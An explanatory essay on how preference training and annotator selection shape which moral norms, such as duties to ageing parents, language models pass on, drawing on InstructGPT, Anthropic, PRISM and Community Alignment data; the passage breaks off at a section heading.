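# Whether preference training can capture minority and relational ethical norms

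## What preference training is and why its annotators matter

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Before a company releases one as an assistant, it adjusts the model in several rounds, some of which use records of people reading two or more answers to the same prompt and marking which is better. Preference training is any training on such records. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as largely about style, and about preferences too subtle to put into numbers. But people also ask these models how they ought to live, and choosing the better answer to such a question can be a moral judgment. It is an open question whether preference training preserves the morals of small groups, or duties that hold only between particular people.

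*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a cross-cultural audit of advice from language models, includes a dilemma that illustrates the problem. An eldest child has a career opportunity abroad that would transform their future. The parents are ageing and need regular support, and the younger siblings cannot manage alone. The extended family and community say the eldest has a duty to stay. The parents say they will be fine, but the child can see they are struggling. The child asks the model what to do.

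Three of the many possible answers:

- **A:** Take the job. You are not obliged to stay.
- **B:** Go, but first arrange your parents' care together with them.
- **C:** Stay. Their need and their wishes come first.

A large model can probably write all three fluently. Training affects which one the child is likely to get.

### From raw text to a finished assistant

The developer first trains the model to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting pretrained model has presumably learned many arguments about what children owe their parents, but it continues text rather than answering questions. In Lambert's example, a model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. If it were given the eldest child's letter, it might well write a second letter to the same advice column.

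In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example answers and trains the model to imitate them. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, hired contractors wrote the examples, and the fine-tuning set held about 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Today developers take most such examples from stronger models. Norms can already enter or drop out at this stage. If every example about family life reflects the same norms, the model may adopt them before anyone has compared any answers.

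Next, the developer gives the fine-tuned model a new prompt and has it respond several times. The responses differ because the model picks each word partly at random. An annotator, a person the developer pays or recruits to judge answers for training, then chooses between the responses or ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed their annotators between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between six and thirty-six preference comparisons. An annotator who ranks the replies to the eldest child in the order C, B, A produces three comparisons: C over B, C over A, and B over A.

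Each comparison records little information. Some interfaces let annotators mark how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers have commonly reduced this to a win or loss before training. Lambert also points out that the winning answer need not be correct, or even good, as long as it is better than the alternatives shown. An annotator who would have chosen answer C, but who sees only two versions of answer A, will be recorded as preferring one version of A.

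Nobody could read and judge every answer that the later training produces, so the developer trains a reward model to judge them. This is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer changed to output a single number, the score. It is trained to score the chosen answer above the rejected one using the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. The reward model can then score answers that no person has seen. A standard reward model takes only the prompt and the answer as input, so an annotator's age, religion or home town can affect the score only through the choices in the training data.

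In the last step the developer optimizes the language model itself. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The developer also subtracts a penalty for straying from the starting point, which is the model as supervised fine-tuning left it. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

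Here r(x,y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, and π_ref is the starting model. D_KL is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets the weight of the penalty for that distance. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd answers for which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a single high-scoring reply.

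The best possible solution has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

So the final chance of an answer depends on both its score and how often the starting model already gave it. In an invented example, the fine-tuned model gives answer C to the eldest child 5% of the time, and the reward model scores C one point above every other answer. With β at 1, the ideal solution gives C about 12.5% of the time. With a weaker penalty, β at 0.25, it gives C about 74% of the time. If C instead scores one point below the others, the ideal solution at β = 0.25 gives it only about 0.1% of the time. An answer that the starting model never gives stays at zero whatever its score. Real training only approximates this solution, but it shifts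 the chances in the same direction.

This whole procedure, with its separate reward model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but takes fewer steps. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation above for the reward. An answer's score then equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The developer can therefore drop the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Each comparison raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and the adjustment is largest when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.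 DPO still relies on the same annotators choosing between the same kind of candidates, so it does not by itself help the model learn a norm that is missing from the comparisons.

### Whose judgment the model picks up

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to the stated preferences of a particular set of people, mainly their contractors and themselves, rather than to "human values" in general. The contractors chose between answers, the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. The annotators were generally judging answers to other people's questions, and they could not see the setting in which an answer would be read. In the running example, someone who has never met the parents decides which advice about them is better.

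How much this should worry anyone depends on what annotators are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers tend to confuse. Annotators may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may have some authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public would. An annotator might prefer C because she thinks an eldest child should stay, when the designers would have picked A. If her job is to extend their judgment, she has made a mistake, and they may correct it or drop her from the project. If she is there as evidence of what people believe, discarding her choice distorts the evidence. If she has authority, the designers need a better reason than disagreement to overrule her. Coyne finds all three roles in published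 work, often mixed in ways that undermine one another.

Human annotators also no longer supply all the comparisons, as developers increasingly have another language model make them, sometimes using written principles. According to Lambert, academic work finds that such data performs about as well, yet the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the mix they use is not public. A growing share of training uses no preferences, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. But a question such as what the eldest child should do still needs a human or AI judge, because no program can check the answer. An AI judge takes its standards from human text, and often from principles that people wrote.

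### Duties to particular people

A relational duty is one you owe to a particular person because of your relationship to them. Philosophers usually call these special obligations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* contrasts with duties we owe to everyone simply as persons. We owe it to everyone not to torture them, but only you (and perhaps your siblings) have a duty to look after an old man because he is your father. A neighbour who helps him out of kindness does not acquire that duty. People choose some of these duties, for example by making a promise, but McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, give commitments to parents as an example of duties that nobody volunteers for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Filial Obligation* calls duties to parents puzzling partly for that reason.

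Children owe their parents at least two things, which are easy to confuse. Care for elders means meeting the needs of parents and older people, such as money, meals, company, or a lift to the doctor. Deference to elders means giving their judgment or wishes special weight in one's decisions. The distinction goes back at least to the *Analects*, where Confucius complains that people have come to think filial piety means feeding one's parents. He objects that this leaves out reverence, and that even dogs and horses do something similar for their own.

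Deference also differs from obedience. The *Analects* at one point defines filial piety as being obedient, though Confucius then explains this as serving, burying and honouring one's parents according to ritual. In the Chinese Text Project's *谏诤*, a chapter on remonstrance from the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks whether simply obeying a father's orders counts as filial piety, and the Master scorns the idea. Another passage of the *Analects*, reproduced on the language-learning site Kekenet, allows a son to object gently to what his parents are doing. If they will not listen, he becomes more respectful but does not give up his purpose. The same page has a rule very close to the eldest child's case. A son should not travel far while his parents are alive, and if he does, he must have a fixed place to go. That rule leans towards C and leaves some room for B.

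Care and deference don't always occur together. A daughter who pays for excellent nurses but ignores everything her parents say has given care without deference. A son who turns down a job because his perfectly healthy father dislikes the idea has deferred without providing care. In the dilemma, the two are hard to separate. The parents say they will be fine, so a child who defers to their words may go, but their evident need and the wider family's views are reasons to stay. Answer C is based on the assumption that the parents' real wishes differ from what they say. Answer B is mostly care, with some deference in the words "together with them", and answer A requires neither.

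### Norms that are rare among the annotators

The annotator pool is all the annotators whose judgments go into one training dataset. For training, a minority norm is one that few people in that pool hold. It may also be rare in the world, like the rule of a small religious order, or it may be common in the world and rare only in the pool. Deference to elders is often the second kind, since whole societies teach it but a pool may contain few people who would let it decide a comparison.

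InstructGPT's pool had about 40 people. If the developer had drawn 40 people at random from the whole world, there would have been about a two-in-three chance that none of them held a norm shared by 1% of humanity. For a norm shared by half of humanity, that chance would have been about one in a trillion. So if a widespread norm is scarce in a real pool, bad luck is not a plausible explanation, and one has to look at how the developer recruited, screened or instructed people. A pool that mirrored the world's population would restore the widespread norm but do little for the religious order, whose members someone would have to recruit deliberately.

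Coyne makes a related point about where minority views get lost. Much of the technical work concentrates on how to combine annotators' choices, but selection and instructions can remove a view before there is anything to combine. For preference training to carry a norm such as deference to elders from the people who hold it to the child who asks for advice, several things have to go right in order:

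1. Someone in the pool holds the norm and judges by it, rather than by a guess at what the employer wants.
2. An answer that expresses it, something like C, is among the candidates.
3. The choice records it. An annotator might pick C over A because C is warmer or better written, and the comparison would look exactly the same.
4. The combination of many people's choices keeps it, instead of averaging it away as noise.
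5. Training passes it on to the model that answers the child.

A later step usually cannot repair an earlier one. A fairer way of combining choices does not help much if nobody saw C. Generalization can partly make up for this, since a reward model might learn to reward respect for parents from comparisons on quite different prompts and then score C highly even if no human has judged it.

Models can also learn norms outside preference training. Supervised fine-tuning can teach a norm by example, and pretraining text is full of norms. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) track the positions a model takes on contested topics during training. They allow that values may enter during pretraining but do not study that stage. So when a finished model tells the eldest child to stay, the answer alone does not show whether any annotator influenced it.

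## Who the annotators are and what they are told to do

If nobody in the annotator pool would ever choose answer C, later stages have very little data that favors it. Companies publish little about their annotators. The most detailed accounts date from 2020 to 2022, when the method was new, and current pools may be quite different.

### InstructGPT's contractors

OpenAI found about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, which supplies data workers. Ouyang and colleagues sent them a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 replied. The nationality percentages appear to correspond to four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one person each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About half of those who gave a nationality were Asian.

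This fits poorly with the common assumption that a narrow pool of annotators is a Western one. OpenAI's previous pool fits it better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that the 21 annotators who answered its survey were more likely to be White and American. But by 2022 the company was paying many people from countries where duties to parents are probably taken seriously. The later survey had no questions about values, so we don't know how many of them would have favoured C.

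The pool was also narrow in age, education and language. Fourteen of the 19 respondents were under 35, one was over 54, and none was 65 or older. Seventeen had a university degree, and they worked almost entirely in English. *LaMDA* (2022), which describes one of Google's first chat models, reports that the company's early pools also had too many people aged 25 to 34. Most of InstructGPT's respondents could have been the eldest child in the dilemma, but hardly any were old enough to be the ageing parents. Older annotators wouldn't necessarily have picked C, since the parents in the dilemma say they will be fine. Still, it is odd to settle what children owe their parents with almost no annotators of the parents' age.

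### Screening and instructions

How OpenAI chose and instructed its contractors might explain which norms reach the model, if nationality doesn't. Applicants took four tests. In the first two, they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and the researchers looked for around 75% agreement with their own judgments, though this cutoff wasn't strict. In the third, applicants wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded the replies. In the fourth, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. OpenAI used this question as a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which it said it could not legally do.

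Screening annotators for agreement with the researchers removes some norms more easily than others. A hypothetical applicant might agree with the researchers on 80% of ordinary questions but on none about family duty. If family duty makes up 5% of the test, her overall agreement is 0.95 × 80%, or 76%, and she passes. If it makes up 10%, she scores 72% and may fail. So the screening is most likely to exclude people whose norms affect many of their judgments, such as those with a strict religious outlook, and could easily admit someone who differs only in a single conviction about parents.

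Some direct evidence also counts against screening as the main explanation. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators from the same suppliers, but did not give them the screening test or use their judgments for training. These annotators ranked the models much as the screened ones did, and agreed with one another slightly more often (77% against 73%). The researchers also divided the training annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose choices they had trained on.

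However, these tests used ordinary customer requests, many of them for pieces of writing. Two people who disagree about what a son owes his father can agree that one product description is better than another. The result makes it less likely that screening distorted the pool's judgments in general, but it provides almost no evidence about how the pool judges moral dilemmas.

During training, the researchers told every annotator who passed the screening to work out what the prompt's writer wanted and to put helpfulness to that person ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told annotators to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness and, in borderline cases, to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

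An annotator from Manila might firmly believe that her own brother should stay, and still find it presumptuous for a company's software to tell a stranger so. If she ranks B above C for that reason, she has followed the rule, and her belief about eldest children has had no effect on the data. The annotation form also had a box to tick if an answer "expresses moral judgment". C obviously does, and so does A, because "you are not obliged to stay" is a moral claim, but someone who takes that claim for granted might not notice. OpenAI collected these ticks separately from the rankings, so they did not directly lower C's score, but annotators may have inferred from the box that moral judgment was a fault.

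At least one instruction to annotators probably did affect the finished model. InstructGPT often hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward humility about what one knows. The same instruction would tend to favour a reply telling the eldest child that there is no single right answer. Ouyang and colleagues also said that the exact effect of different instructions needed more study, and Coyne was still asking for that research in 2026. It seems plausible that instructions matter more than annotators' nationality on questions of family duty, but nobody appears to have tested this.

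### Anthropic's busiest workers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recruited its annotators mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the workers were based in the US and that roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed how sophisticated and varied those people's conversations were, kept the workers they preferred, and added others from Upwork to form a select group of around 30.

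The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant. They banned a few for very poor work but did not drop workers for choosing the "wrong" answer, so an annotator who favoured C was unlikely to lose her job over it. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', the two agreed about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This pool was much closer to the Western stereotype. Of the 28 select workers who answered a survey, 19 were White, three were Asian, and none was over 54. Among 115 workers in the wider group, three were Asian and two were 65 or older. The researchers had tried recruiting internationally but thought the data was considerably worse, a judgment they based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. They usually judged quality by how well people wrote and how interesting their conversations were. That standard is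 reasonable, but it could unintentionally exclude people with different norms.

Anthropic's workers also wrote the prompts whose answers they judged, so a comparison about ageing parents would exist only if one of them raised the subject. About 20 people supplied most of the conversations, so that depended heavily on what those 20 thought to ask. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), another Anthropic project, had a similar imbalance. It used 324 US-based workers to provoke models into bad behaviour, and about 50 of them produced some 80% of the attacks. The size of a pool of workers can therefore be a poor guide to how many people's judgments shape the model.

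### The odds of missing a norm

A random pool of 40 people would probably miss a norm held by 1% of the population. For a norm held by 3%, the chance that a random pool of n people contains no holder is

$$0.97^{\,n}$$

For 40 people this is about 30%. For 20, roughly the number who supplied most of Anthropic's early data, it is 54%, and for 100 it is 5%.

A larger pool makes it unlikely that nobody in it holds the norm, but it doesn't give the norm more weight. If everyone does the same amount of work, people who hold the norm will on average make 3% of the comparisons, whether the pool has 40 people or 40,000. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, for cost reasons. If the eldest child's letter had been among the prompts, there would have been a 97% chance that it went to somebody who didn't hold the norm.

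Random recruitment is also a generous assumption, because people who share a norm often share a language, a place or a generation. If all of them live where the supplier doesn't recruit, or cannot work in English, no pool, however large, will include them.

### What changed when researchers asked more people

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a far more varied group of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific, where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models. Two could be about anything, two were about something that mattered to the participant, such as family or religion, and two were about something that divided their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer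 on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

The researchers deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good. They linked every rating to the participant's profile, so anyone using the data can see who disagreed with whom. The sample includes groups chosen to resemble the populations of Britain and the United States, plus smaller groups from elsewhere with quotas for each region. It still leans White, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English.

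Different people preferred different models. Of the 21 models in the study, one ranked seven places lower among participants from Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa. Disagreements remained when people with different backgrounds asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists. Rankings also shifted considerably between random samples of 100 people, so some differences between groups may be noise.

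In the experiment closest to the problem of annotator pools, Kirk and colleagues drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a representative sample, found the model that group rated highest, and calculated how satisfied the whole population would be with it. They also drew groups of 100 made up only of men, only of White people, or only of people aged 45 and over. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that suited the population badly. Groups drawn from a single demographic tended to choose models that were worse for everybody else.

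Groups of 100 White participants seemed to choose slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but their choices left non-White people worse off. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have counted the White groups' choices as an improvement. No model came close to pleasing everyone. In the American data, even the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

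PRISM has limits as evidence about norms. The groups chose among finished models, and nobody trained a new model on each group's preferences. The models differed in response length, formatting and how often they refused to answer, as well as in any moral outlook. The qualities participants said they valued in the survey were also only weakly related to what they rewarded in conversation, although the researchers caution that the task design may be partly responsible. The study is therefore good evidence that the choice of annotators affects which model wins, but it doesn't show whether a pool with more people who believe in deference would produce a model that recommends it.

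### Three jobs an annotator might have

OpenAI and Anthropic recruited differently partly because they wanted different things from their annotators. Coyne's three annotator roles help explain this, because each calls for a different way of recruiting, instructing and checking people. In the table, the evidence role has two rows, one for each kind of evidence. The last column applies the roles to the running example.

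| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | An annotator who favours C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgment | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare it with the designers' own answers | She is wrong if the designers prefer A, and they may correct or drop her |
| Give evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Given what you know, would this advice do harm? | See whether annotators agree | She is probably mistaken if most disagree, unless she knows something they don't |
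| Give evidence about a community's beliefs | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would your community approve of this advice? | Don't expect agreement | She counts towards the share of people who favour C |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Should the system give this answer? | Don't expect agreement | She has a vote, which may lose but which the designers can't discard as an error |

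Coyne places InstructGPT closest to the first row because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. This may best explain why having so many Asian annotators need not produce a model with Asian norms. If the job is to reproduce somebody else's judgment, good annotators from Dhaka and Denver should give the same answers. Recruiting in more countries would then change who gets paid but do little to change the model.

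Coyne sees Anthropic's 2022 project as closer to gathering evidence. But both companies mixed the roles. OpenAI asked applicants which cultural groups they understood, which makes sense only if annotators know things the designers don't, and then screened them for agreement with the designers. Anthropic let workers use their own judgment, but also ran a chat channel where researchers discussed difficult cases with them. Coyne worries that when a company steers its annotators' judgment and then says it relied on that judgment, it seems to have passed on responsibility that it actually kept.

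Which role suits annotators depends on which part of the eldest child's question they are answering. Whether the parents can manage without help is a factual matter, and somebody who has looked after frail parents may judge it better than a 25-year-old who hasn't. Whether people in the child's community would condemn leaving is a matter of what they believe. Reasonable people go on disagreeing about questions like what the child ought to do, all things considered. Coyne thinks that if no independent standard settles this last question, annotators can't be providing evidence, and the designers should either use their own judgment openly or give a representative group real authority. A moral realist would reject the premise that no independent standard settles it, because they think there is a fact about what the child should do.

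Even if annotators had real authority, a small group's norm could still have little influence. In a representative group, a norm held by 3% of people would get about 3% of the votes. Coyne treats diversity as a separate aim from representation because diversity can justify giving a minority some influence even where proportional voting would give it almost none.

### When a model does the judging

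In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a set of principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. Human feedback enters only through these principles, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Related methods give the judging model a rubric, or list of criteria. According to *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), people write some of these rubrics and models write others.

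Anthropic's recent documents show that it uses both human and AI judges. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude and explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data for future versions of the model, including rankings of possible answers. In its September 2026 system card (a safety and testing report) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that it still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. The passage on these workers doesn't give their number, countries, ages or instructions, or the share of comparisons they make. Outsiders knew considerably more about Anthropic's annotators in 2022. Written principles clearly guide much of the judging now, but the documents don't show how much human judging they have replaced.

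The judgment that enters this way comes from at least two sources. The first is whoever writes the principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people as authors, together with several Claude models and many other contributors. Anthropic also asked outside experts for comments. The second is the judging model, which interprets the principles in each case. Coyne argues that the model's understanding of the principles' wording comes from the enormous body of text it learned from, which may contain independent moral thinking, community standards or a mixture.

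For example, Anthropic's summary of the constitution describes treating users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. A judging model could rank A above C on this principle, because C tells an adult what to do. It could also rank C quite highly if it treats being a dependable son or daughter as part of the child's own good. The principle doesn't settle which reading is right, so the ranking depends heavily on what the model learned about families beforehand.

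Using an AI judge can also remove rare norms from the preference data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares aligning a model with the way courts develop law, points out that a single model's feedback will be relatively predictable from case to case, whereas people get tired and distracted. But if 3% of a human pool prefers C to A, C will win about 3% of those comparisons, while a perfectly consistent AI judge that slightly prefers A will never choose C. The data will then lack the dissenting choices that a more careful method of combining judgments might have picked up.

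A written principle, by contrast, doesn't depend on who is in the annotator pool. One sentence telling the judge to take duties to parents seriously could influence every relevant comparison, even if no annotator held the norm. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that such a change would spread faster than one that required teaching a crowd of workers a new policy and having them annotate everything again. A small community's norm is therefore much easier to include, provided that the few people who write the principles have heard of it and want to include it. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of outsiders chooses the principles. Its members can add a norm that the company's staff would have overlooked, but if only 3% of the public holds that norm, its supporters would still have to persuade the rest of the group.

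## Which answers annotators get to choose between

Recruiting annotators who favour answer C does little good if C is not among the candidates, because the data will then record them as preferring some version of A or B. A language model usually writes the candidates, so annotators' choices are usually limited to the kinds of answers such models tend to write.

### What people chose and what models wrote

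In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared the answers people prefer with the answers models tend to give. YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for tips on public speaking, and chose a favourite from four short answers to each.

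One of the four was the default answer from Llama 3.3 70B, a model made by Meta. The researchers had picked the other three by hand to differ in values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them. Most of the sets used one of two scales that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values:

- **Traditional to secular-rational.** The traditional end stresses religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority, and established custom. The secular-rational end stresses reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change.
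- **Survival to self-expression.** The survival end stresses economic and physical security, and goes with low trust and tolerance. The self-expression end stresses diversity, equality and having a say in decisions.

Answer C belongs near the traditional end of the first scale, and answer A near the secular-rational end.

People within each of the five countries differed widely on both scales, but the countries looked much alike. The researchers attributed this similarity to how ordinary the prompts were. On questions like these, at least, hiring annotators in more countries would not by itself bring in many new values, because the disagreement already exists within each country.

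The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts, and used another model, GPT-4o, to judge whether each answer was more or less traditional than the balanced one. In English, nearly all the models scored as secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of people matched them. Zhang and colleagues counted a person as a match if they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on each of the two scales. This count is generous because it includes people far more secular than any of the models.

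The 41% describes what people picked when they passed over Llama's default answer, so it doesn't show that the other 59% dislike what models write. American participants chose the default 61% of the time, when random choice would have given 25%. The figure was 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The researchers left choices of the default out of their main scores because it usually leaned the same way as one of the hand-picked answers, which would have skewed the options. That makes sense for measuring how people's values vary.

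### The odds that the answer is there at all

The contents of a typical set of candidates matter most for preference training. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from the same model in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer, and 30% included one expressing survival values, averaged across the models. Making the models choose their words more randomly did not reliably help.

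If the four answers are independent draws, and each has a chance p of being traditional, then

$$1-(1-p)^4 = 0.15$$

which makes p about 4%. By the same arithmetic, a set of nine answers, the most that InstructGPT's annotators ranked at once, would include a traditional one about 31% of the time. A developer would need 23 answers to reach 60%. Even this may be too hopeful. If a model answers a few prompts traditionally every time and the rest never, drawing more answers to the rest won't produce anything new.

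Now suppose that 20% of the annotator pool holds the norm. An annotator can vote for it only if she holds it and the set contains an answer that expresses it, so the share of comparisons that can record such a vote is

$$0.20 \times 0.15 = 0.03$$

or 3%. Doubling the number of people who hold the norm raises this to 6%, while putting a traditional answer in every set raises it to 20%. If every single annotator held the norm, the share would still be only 15%. All of these are upper limits, since someone who holds the norm may still choose a different answer because it is clearer or kinder.

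It is hard to say how far the 15% applies to duties to parents. The traditional end of the scale is broad, and on everyday prompts it often has nothing to do with parents. For "How do I get a good score on the SAT?", an American university entrance test, the hand-picked traditional answer praises hard work, discipline and trusted teachers. A model could easily write many such answers without ever telling anyone to turn down a job for their mother. GPT-4o also mislabelled between 16% and 20% of the hand-labelled examples on this scale, depending on the language, so a figure as low as 15% is only a rough estimate.

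Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers when prompted in Hindi. This suggests that they can express such values but don't do so by default in English. A developer who collects comparisons only in English may therefore be looking at the model's least varied answers.

### Why using more models helps less than one would expect

An obvious remedy is to take candidate answers from several companies' models, as PRISM did with 21 models, but this works only if the models differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and measured the similarity of the answers, with identical texts scoring 1. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers from the same model were even more alike, averaging above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Two models wrote identical mottos for a self-help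 page.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed many of the same answers and found that two answers to one prompt typically score about 0.7 for similarity even when they express different ideas. Sharing a topic, a language and a chatty style is enough to make them look similar. Some convergence remained after allowing for this, since the original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas did. But nobody had measured how much people's own answers to the same requests vary.

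When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, and the rest were spread over many rarer images. Advice to the eldest child about parents could easily follow the same pattern, with most answers giving some mixture of A and B and only a few giving C. Someone who sampled thousands of answers would then find C, but an annotator who saw four probably wouldn't.

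Preference training itself seems to be part of the cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which models kept their variety through supervised fine-tuning and lost it during DPO. If so, a developer who draws candidate answers from a preference-trained model gives annotators a narrower choice in the next round. A norm that did badly in one round would have fewer chances to win votes in the next, even if the new annotators liked it.

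### Asking for answers that differ

As an alternative, Zhang and colleagues told a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming any values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one answer of a given kind makes another of that kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%. In the earlier example, where 20% of the pool holds the norm, annotators could now vote for it in up to 12% of comparisons.

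One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Under ordinary sampling, GPT-4o replied "Of course!" four times and asked each time what was on the user's mind. When the researchers asked for answers reflecting diverse values, one answer suggested spending five minutes on the task first, and another made a case for slowing down to talk.

To test whether this affects training, the researchers paired the opening prompts from PRISM with three different sets of candidate answers: ordinary samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o took the place of the annotators and always chose the answer closest to a given value, such as traditional values. This simulates a pool of annotators who all hold that value and judge by it alone, so if training still fails, the candidate answers are the likely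 cause.

They used four methods to steer two Llama models towards the chosen value. The simplest was to put ten examples of preferred answers in the model's instructions. The others were supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, DPO, and GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes new answers and a judge scores them. The table gives the results for traditional values with the larger model. It shows how often GPT-4o judged the adapted model's answer more traditional than the original model's, so 50% means no change.

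| Method | Ordinary samples, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Deliberately varied, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the instructions | 51% | 52% | 59% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 54% | 71% |
| DPO | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| GRPO | 62% | 59% | 79% |

With ordinary samples, DPO taught the model nothing about traditional values, even though the judge scored answers only on those values. Using answers from PRISM's 21 models barely helped. GRPO did somewhat better, perhaps because the model writes new answers during training, so the judge can reward a traditional answer that was never in the data. But when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak, some models trained with GRPO on PRISM's answers ended up answering "no" to almost everything.

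The varied answers beat PRISM's in 31 of the 32 combinations of two models, four values and four methods. The exception was the smaller model when the researchers used examples in the instructions to steer it towards survival values.

This is strong evidence that preference training can fail when the candidate answers are too alike, even if the annotators all agree. It is weaker evidence that more varied answers would let it capture a norm such as deference to elders. The researchers regard their positive result as the less secure one, because they tested it only on the two broad scales. Some of the trained models' answers also suggest that they had learned traditional values rather superficially. When asked about making a small sustainable garden, one model addressed its reply to "the Traditionalist" and recommended heirloom vegetables and classic materials. GPT-4o may well rate that answer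 as traditional, but it is little evidence that the model can judge when a son should stay at home.

Even when the candidates vary, annotators who agree with C may reject it if the model writes it as a caricature, in which a stern voice lectures the child about duty. The norm would then lose for reasons unrelated to its merits. A model asked for "diverse values" can also leave some out. The rule of a small religious order might never come up, however many answers the developer requests, unless the instructions name it or a member of the order writes an answer.

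### A dataset built this way

Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, an open dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators saw three deliberately varied answers and one default answer in the opening round of each conversation, and four varied answers in later rounds. The instructions told them to rely only on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want, nearly the opposite of what OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question.

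Only 4% of the Indian annotators and 12% of the American ones were 55 or older, partly because older people found the software hard to use and needed help by video call. All the annotators needed some English. They marked only their favourite of the four answers, so, as *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) points out, it is impossible to tell how they would have ordered the other three.

### How often anyone asks about parents

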